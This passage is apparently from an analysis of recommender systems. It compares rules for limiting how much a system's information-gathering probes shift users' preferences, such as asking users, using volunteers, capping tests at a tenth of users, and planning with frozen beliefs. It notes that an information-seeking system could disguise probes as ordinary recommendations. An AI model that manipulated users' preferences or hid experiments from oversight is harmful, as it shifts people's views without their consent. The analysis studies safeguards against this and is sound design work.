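|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen beliefs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe everyone | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ask, then personalise for those who answer "firm" | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Ask, then probe those who answer "firm" | 3.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Probe volunteers only | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Probe a random tenth | 0.35 | 0.15 | 3 |

Only asking users whether their preferences are firm causes twice as much shift as probing everyone, because the system accepts the answers of malleable users who think they are firm. The answers would have to be right more than 90% of the time for asking to cause less shift than probing. But asking first and then probing only those who answer "firm" reduces the average shift by four fifths and slightly raises the score. This looks like the best of the six rules, since a single neutral question probably has little effect on users.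 It depends on people knowing something about how changeable they are, and the figure of 80% for the accuracy of their answers is an assumption.

Testing only volunteers does almost as well here because most malleable users don't volunteer. If 60% of malleable users volunteered and only 20% of firm users did, the average score would fall to 0.1 and the average shift would rise to 0.9. Consent would still matter to the people involved, but it would no longer keep probes away from the users they affect most. Using volunteers also makes it easier to justify the long trials that reveal users who change slowly.

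A cap on the share of users tested is the easiest rule to state. Wu and colleagues say that testing on a small percentage of traffic, such as 10%, is standard practice at internet companies. The cap limits how many people the system probes but not how far it moves each of them. Since bigger pushes are usually more informative, a system allowed only a few tests has a reason to make each one larger. Because the type of test also matters, showing a random tenth of users the full personalised feed would cause an average shift of 1.5, as much as giving everyone the small probe.

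The cap also has to cover probes that look like ordinary recommendations, because a system that plans to gain information can choose informative clips for the other 90% of users too. Frozen beliefs prevent this, since the system then has no reason to choose a clip for what it will reveal. It would also have no reason to ask a question or recruit a volunteer, so the designers would have to build those steps in.

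A platform could therefore combine the rules. The deployed system would plan with frozen beliefs, while researchers ran tests on volunteers and gave it the results. This would let the system move off the neutral feed without giving it any say over the experiments. Its penalty would still average over people. If the researchers found that a quarter of some group was malleable, at a weight of 1 the system would start the personalised feed for the whole group, and each malleable member would shift by up to 30 unless the system kept checking and stopped in time.
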